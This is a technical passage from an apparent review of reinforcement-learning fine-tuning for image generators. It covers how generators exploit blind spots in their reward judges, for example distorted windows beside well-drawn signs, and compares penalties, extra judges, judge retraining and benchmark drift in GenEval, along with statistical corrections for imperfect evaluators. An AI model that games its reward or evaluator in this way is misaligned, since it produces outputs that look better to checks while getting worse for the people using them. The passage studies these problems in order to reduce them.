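Suppose an image with a bold sign and bent windows and a plainer, undistorted image are equally likely at first, and the bold one scores 0.1 higher. The bold image ends up 12 times as likely as the plainer one with β = 0.04, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. But the penalty holds back a real improvement that scores 0.1 higher just as much, because the formula includes only the reward, not the true quality.

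He and colleagues measured this cost. HPSv3 is again the independent preference score, and none of these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation.

| Training on lettering | Steps | Lettering | HPSv3 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.57 |
| Penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.64 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.65 |
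| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 0.60 |

The ordinary penalty prevented the loss of quality but left the lettering score six points lower. The runs were compared after the same number of steps, so the results don't show whether stopping the unpenalised run at 0.86 would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping did work equally well for text models, because true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

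GARDO, the method in the fourth and fifth rows, penalises only about a tenth of the images, those that the training judge ranks much higher than two other judges do. It periodically moves the reference point to the current generator, and it gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. After 600 steps, it had nearly all the lettering gain and no loss on HPSv3 or GenEval. By 1,400 steps, both scores had fallen below their starting values, so even this method may only have delayed the losses. It can't select an image whose fault all three judges miss.

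A strong penalty also limits how well the generator learns skills it lacks at the start. He and colleagues trained a generator on pictures of one to nine objects and tested it on pictures of ten. Before training, it was right 1% of the time. Training with a strong ordinary penalty raised this to 9%, training without a penalty raised it to 28%, and training with GARDO raised it to 38%.

### Adding judges that see different faults

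In the shop-front example, a second judge would stop the damage if it checked the windows, but not if it also checked only the signs. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector only partly solved the problem, because neither reliably detected malformed objects. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly found that using several rewards together delayed the decline and made it milder, but did not prevent it when training ran long enough.

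Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to find a better way of asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained unrealistic faults. When they added its answer to the HPS reward, the realism score of the larger Janus-Pro model rose from 0.55 before training to 0.66, whereas training with HPS alone lowered it to 0.47. The aesthetic score was 0.58, lower than the 0.65 reached with HPS alone but still higher than before training.

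Ban and colleagues combined their preference judge with questions about whether the image contained everything in the prompt and, for strict prompts, whether it contained anything unwanted. Training with this combination raised FLUX.2-dev's share of comparisons won from 51% to 64%, and took Ideogram 4 from losing most comparisons to winning 55%. People confirmed both improvements in blind votes, where FLUX.2-dev gained 57 rating points and Ideogram 4 gained 20.

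The researchers then examined 205 of the trained FLUX.2-dev's failures and found two recurring faults, unwanted garbled text and a drift towards photographic style. If a VLM detected either fault in an image, the image lost any positive reward from the preference judge, but images without the faults got no bonus. With a bonus for avoiding the faults, the generator won only 53% of comparisons, compared with 63% without one, perhaps because the bonus gave it another score to exploit.

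Extra judges also have drawbacks. He et al. found that a generator learned lettering much more slowly from a mixture of three rewards than from the lettering reward alone. Ban et al. used one VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer all their questions and built their preference judge from the same model, so all their judges could miss a fault that this VLM can't detect.

### Retraining the judge as the generator changes

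Retraining the judge on the generator's new images should help the judge stay accurate as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for RL, assuming that each new judge is as good for the current generator as the first judge was for the original. Splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new judge for each, adds b·d·log k to true quality. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, using two rounds instead of one would raise true quality at d = 2.7 from 1.4 to 2.3. Gao and colleagues didn't test this experimentally, and the calculation depends on new labels from the true standard in every round.

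Once the judge has fallen behind the generator, its verdicts can't serve as those labels, because it would mark the bent windows as faultless. In their survey of flawed rewards, Wang and colleagues warn that judges and generators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

People can supply the labels instead, and Ban and colleagues' results suggest how many votes that might take. Their trained FLUX.2-dev won 54% of comparisons with the original when the judge was trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 votes, and 64% with all 5.6 million. A developer who retrained the judge would need new votes on the generator's latest images, but could ask for them mainly where faults had appeared, as Ban and colleagues did with their 205 failures.

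Several methods avoid new human labels by using a collection of good images as the standard. *AdaGen* (2026) trains a judge to tell real images from generated ones and updates it alongside the system that controls how the generator makes each image. *The Image as Its Own Reward* retrains its judge whenever generated images score higher on average than the reference images. For video, *CoRe* (2026) updates its judge ten times on fresh outputs before each update to the generator.

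These labels are free and never run out, but they record only where an image came from, not what is wrong with it. If most real shop fronts have straight windows and most generated ones don't, the judge can learn to notice bent windows, but it can equally learn to notice a harmless difference in colour or grain, which training will then remove instead. The labels also become misleading if the generator surpasses the reference images. A generated sign with perfect lettering would still count as a bad example, and the retraining rule in *The Image as Its Own Reward* would treat real progress as a sign that the generator was exploiting its judge.

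A judge that keeps changing also makes training less stable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports this problem for a music generator, whose reward shifted with each update to the judge.

Developers can also write a program that creates faults, as TextPecker does. Because the label comes from the program that made the change, it is correct however far the judge lags behind the generator. A similar program could bend the windows in photographs of shop fronts. But someone has to know which faults to create, and a judge trained this way may still miss other distortions that a generator produces.

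## How improvement beyond the judge could be measured

A judge can't confirm that a generator has stopped making an error it can't see, because the judge's pass rate is the same whether the error appears in one image in ten or in none. Showing that a generator has surpassed its judge therefore requires a separate evaluator, and most image studies, including the PromptEcho and Janus-Pro experiments, use another model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, to score its generators on OneIG-Bench. Such a model may miss the same faults as the judge, and researchers rarely measure how often it errs on the new generator's images.

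### How GenEval fell out of step with people

The best-documented case is *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts, each describing one or two kinds of object. A detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, finds the objects in each generated image. A script compares their number and position with the prompt, and a second model, CLIP, identifies their colours. An image passes only if everything matches.

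Five people checked each of 1,200 images. GenEval's automatic verdict agreed with them 83% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five gave the same answer, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time, which implies agreement of about 63% on the other 340. It made mistakes on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight generators, with three people checking each image. The last column of the table gives the calculated score that GenEval would report if it always accepted 80% of correct images and 19% of faulty ones.

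| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score if t = 0.80 and f = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 53.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 75.4 |
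| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 75.8 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points below it for Gemini. It also ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. When the generators received longer, rewritten prompts, people scored the four newest at 94.8% or higher, so the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement.

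Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in what generated pictures look like. COCO's dining tables, for example, usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table in a picture by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but missed the one in a correct picture by BAGEL.

The widening gap doesn't prove that the detector now makes more mistakes per image. A gap of 17.7 points means that it disagrees with people on at least 17.7% of Gemini's images, so agreement is at most about 82%, but it was only 83% in 2023. Then, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images roughly cancelled out in the total. Once most images are correct, few faulty ones are left to accept, so wrong rejections dominate. The last column shows that fixed error rates alone could produce a gap as large as Gemini's.

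At those rates, even a flawless generator would score only 80%. Flow-GRPO used RL with this detector as the judge to raise a generator's score to 95%, and some of that rise probably came from drawing objects in a way the detector recognises.

There is better evidence that judges themselves become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen VLMs using VQAScore, the probability a VLM gives to "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. They measured how often a correct image scores higher than a faulty one, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of images that are correct. Each VLM did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on later ones.

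### The replacement and the audit

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, such as one for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Each prompt contains three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations). People judged that the best generator got 85.3% of the elements right, but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question about each element of the prompt and records the probability it gives to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of elements that are right, and the geometric mean is a score for the whole prompt. If three elements get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, a correct image gets a higher geometric mean than a faulty one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA also declined less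 on generators newer than the VLM, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA ranks images better than it measures accuracy. On whole prompts, it gave Gemini 44.6 and Qwen-Image 33.8, while people gave them 31.0 and 26.8. This widened Gemini's lead from 4.2 points to 10.8. Soft-TIFA's scores may be higher partly because it uses a geometric mean, which can exceed the chance that every element is right. If ten elements each have a 0.9 probability of being right, their geometric mean is 0.9, but the chance that all ten are right is only 35% if they are independent.

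Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, examined images that GenEval rejected. Their method, EPIC, checks each image against a list of requirements taken from the prompt, and edits or regenerates the image if it fails to meet one. GenEval failed 227 of EPIC's images. GPT-5.5 then checked these and accepted 190 (84%), including all 16 failures on prompts that asked only for two objects.

Mun and colleagues point out that 84% isn't the share of correct images that GenEval rejects. Their results by category imply 2,212 images, of which GenEval passed 1,985. If all of those were correct and GPT-5.5 was right to accept the other 190, then 98% of EPIC's images were correct and GenEval rejected 9% of the correct ones. But the audit didn't cover the images GenEval passed, and the auditor was also a model. An auditor that accepted 84% of images regardless of what they showed would have produced about the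 same total. To establish the true error rates, people would need to check samples of both the passed and the failed images.

### Correcting a pass rate

If researchers know t and f, they can correct a judge's pass rate without replacing the judge. When a share p of the images is correct, the pass rate is r = pt + (1 − p)f, so

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

If the pass rate is 0.64, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the result is (0.64 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.24/0.4, or 60%. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies errors, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the result by 2.5 points.

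A larger problem arises if someone measured t and f on an older generator. In the filtering example where invisible faults limit the generator to 86% correct images, the judge starts with t = 0.8 and f = 0.35. After one round, 77% of the images are correct and the judge passes 74%, which the old rates "correct" to 87%. At the limit, the judge passes 80% of everything, and the formula gives

(0.80 − 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.35) = 1

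A developer would conclude that every image was correct, although one in seven still had a fault. The correction fails here because f has risen to 0.8.

The corrected estimate can also be too low. Suppose a new generator gets 95% of its images right, but they look so unfamiliar that GenEval's t falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while f stays at 0.19. The pass rate is then 67%, and a correction based on the old t and f gives 79% instead of 95%.

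Researchers may know only the bounds within which the judge's rates of passing correct outputs (t) and incorrect ones (f) lie. If t is between 0.75 and 0.85 and f is between 0.3 and 0.5, a pass rate of 0.64 is compatible with a true accuracy (p) from 40% to 76%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) narrow this range by combining a small set of outputs labelled by people with a much larger set scored only by the judge. They choose the values of p, t and f that make both sets of results most probable, while keeping t and f within intervals estimated from the human labels. The labelled outputs come from the model being evaluated, so the rates aren't out of date.

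In tests on toxic and unsafe text, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Letting the rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Grouping by confidence would probably help less with invisible errors in images, since the judge may be as confident about images with these errors as about correct ones.

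Shen and colleagues also prove that fixing t and f at slightly wrong values leaves an error that more data cannot remove. When failures are rare, an error in t matters more than an equal error in f. If 90% of images are correct, for example, a small error in t shifts the result of the formula above nine times as much.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A simpler way to combine people and judges is to correct the judge's pass rate directly, without estimating t and f. Suppose a judge passes 78% of 100,000 images. On 500 images that people have also checked, the judge passes 77% and people pass 82%. Adding the five-point difference to 78% gives an estimate that people would pass 83% of all the images. This removes the judge's bias on average, but the difference is uncertain because it comes from only 500 images.

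Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no debiasing method can more than halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision when the judge's accuracy on a model's outputs is at least 50% but no higher than the share of those outputs that are correct. This limit holds even with unlimited judge verdicts.

Intuitively, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. If 10% of a generator's images have faults and the judge is wrong about 10% of the images, people have to check many images to measure the judge's bias, just as they would to measure the faults directly. The judge's verdicts still carry some information, so the best method does somewhat better than one that ignores them.

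The exact saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. With the best possible method, the number of labels falls to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original number, where

ρ² = p(1 − p)(t − f)² / (r(1 − r))

Under the theorem's condition, ρ² is at most one half and often much smaller. In the filtering model with random mistakes, after two rounds the generator is right on 86% of its images and the judge on 77% of its verdicts. ρ² is then about 0.10, so even unlimited verdicts would replace only about a tenth of the human labels. If all the remaining faults are invisible to the judge, ρ² is zero and its verdicts replace no human labels.

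The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly chosen outputs, an unbiased estimate and no further information about individual outputs. Dorner and colleagues show that the standard debiasing method has a similar limit when the judge gives probabilities. Choosing outputs more cleverly might save somewhat more labels, though in their tests it rarely saved more than half. All their experiments used text, and judges saved more than half the labels only when evaluating models weaker than themselves.

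The mathematics also applies to images, but the condition has to hold for the particular prompts. It holds for Gemini on GenEval, where people accept 93% of the images and the detector judges at most 82% correctly. It probably doesn't hold for GenEval 2, because even the best generator satisfies only about a third of the prompts and a useful judge is right more often than that. GenOlympiad's procedure, which agreed with people on 95.3% of questions, could in principle replace about four-fifths of the human labels for those questions. Model judges are therefore most useful for evaluation on prompts where generators still fail often, and become less useful as a generator masters the skill being tested.

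Without any human labels, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions scored against the judge's own answers. Suppose the judge answers 70% of the questions correctly, and two better models get all of those right plus another 10% and 20% of the questions. Their true accuracies are 80% and 90%, but the more accurate model disagrees with the judge more often, so it scores 80% while the other scores 90%. This exact reversal doesn't carry over to an image judge, which checks a picture instead of supplying its own, but GenEval's ranking of Gemini is a milder example of the same problem.

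### Choosing an independent evaluator

Expert raters provide the most direct evidence, because they can count a particular fault in images from before and after training. They need to check many more images as faults become rare. If one generator is right 97% of the time and another 98%, raters would have to check about 1,950 images from each for the difference to equal two standard errors. Results from different groups of experts are also hard to compare. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts rate language models on business decisions, notes that a new group would give different numbers and that adding later models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. For images, the same raters could judge old and new generators together without knowing which was which.

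Preference votes from the public are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues object that scores trained on these votes combine attractiveness, realism and agreement with the prompt in one number. For example, a generator can win more votes by using brighter colours without improving its spelling.

Mun and colleagues asked 25 volunteers separate questions about image quality and agreement with the prompt, without telling them which method had made each image. On the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark, EPIC had raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896 compared with generating a single image. On agreement with the prompt, the volunteers favoured EPIC 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, with an interval from 50.1% to 58.0%. The difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with 600 ratings, the study didn't confirm the automatic gain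 or rule out a modest one.

A model judge can't replace many human votes. If two generators are about equally good and the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, the squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and theirs is 0.16, so using the judge would reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 16%.

Prompts with exact requirements make images easier for people to judge. A rater can count bicycles, or copy out the text on a sign without knowing what the prompt asked for. In a pilot for GenEval 2, where people checked each element separately, all three raters agreed in 91% of cases. On the original GenEval prompts, where they answered one question about the whole image, all three agreed in 85%. The prompts also differed, so the question format may not explain the higher agreement. Exact prompts test only what they specify, so a generator could get better at drawing bicycles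 and cows while getting worse at drawing hands.

A stronger judge that played no part in training is the cheapest option and can score every saved version of a generator. *DynEval* (2026) reports that its specialised evaluator, which has 4 billion parameters, correlates better with human judgments than earlier evaluators do across 11 benchmarks. But a high correlation on existing images may not last, as GenEval's history shows.

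A separate copy of the same model is also not an independent evaluator. EPIC uses Qwen3-VL-32B to parse prompts and make some of its checks, and the same VLM scored its GenEval 2 results in a test with five random starting points. The overlap is only partial because most of EPIC's checks come from other tools, but a second evaluator from another model family would be more convincing. Researchers would still need to measure its t and f for the fault in question on the new generator's images.

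A generator's score varies by chance with any evaluator. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates this variation at about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein with one image per prompt. Averaging over four images per prompt halves the variation, but a one-point gain could still be due to chance.

### Faults that people also miss

Human raters are also likely to miscount objects in a crowd, overlook a wrong stroke in a script they don't read, and miss faults that the prompt gives them no reason to look for, such as an inconsistent shadow. Generated images can be hard to make sense of, which is partly why Ghosh and colleagues had raters list every object they recognised before answering other questions. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to crowdworkers. If the majority of raters is less accurate than the generator, their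 labels need correction too.

Taking the majority verdict of several people, as Kamath and colleagues did, can make this worse. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a small fault, independently of the others, a majority of three notices it only 35% of the time. Counting an image as faulty if at least one of the three reports a fault would raise the detection rate to 78%, but would also reject more correct images. To measure how often raters miss a fault, researchers could mix in images to which a program has added the fault, along with clean copies, and count how many of each the raters accept. That would give t and f for the people as well as for the judge.
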